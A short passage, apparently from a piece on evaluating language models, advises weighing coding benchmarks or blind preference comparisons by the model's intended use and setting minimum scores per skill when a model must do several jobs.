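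When the two measures still disagree, the choice between them should depend on the intended use. For a coding agent whose work has to pass tests, coding benchmarks should count more than votes on style. For a writing assistant, blind comparisons should count more than a two-point loss in competition mathematics. If the model has to do both jobs, it is reasonable to set a minimum score for each important skill and pick whichever qualifying model people prefer.
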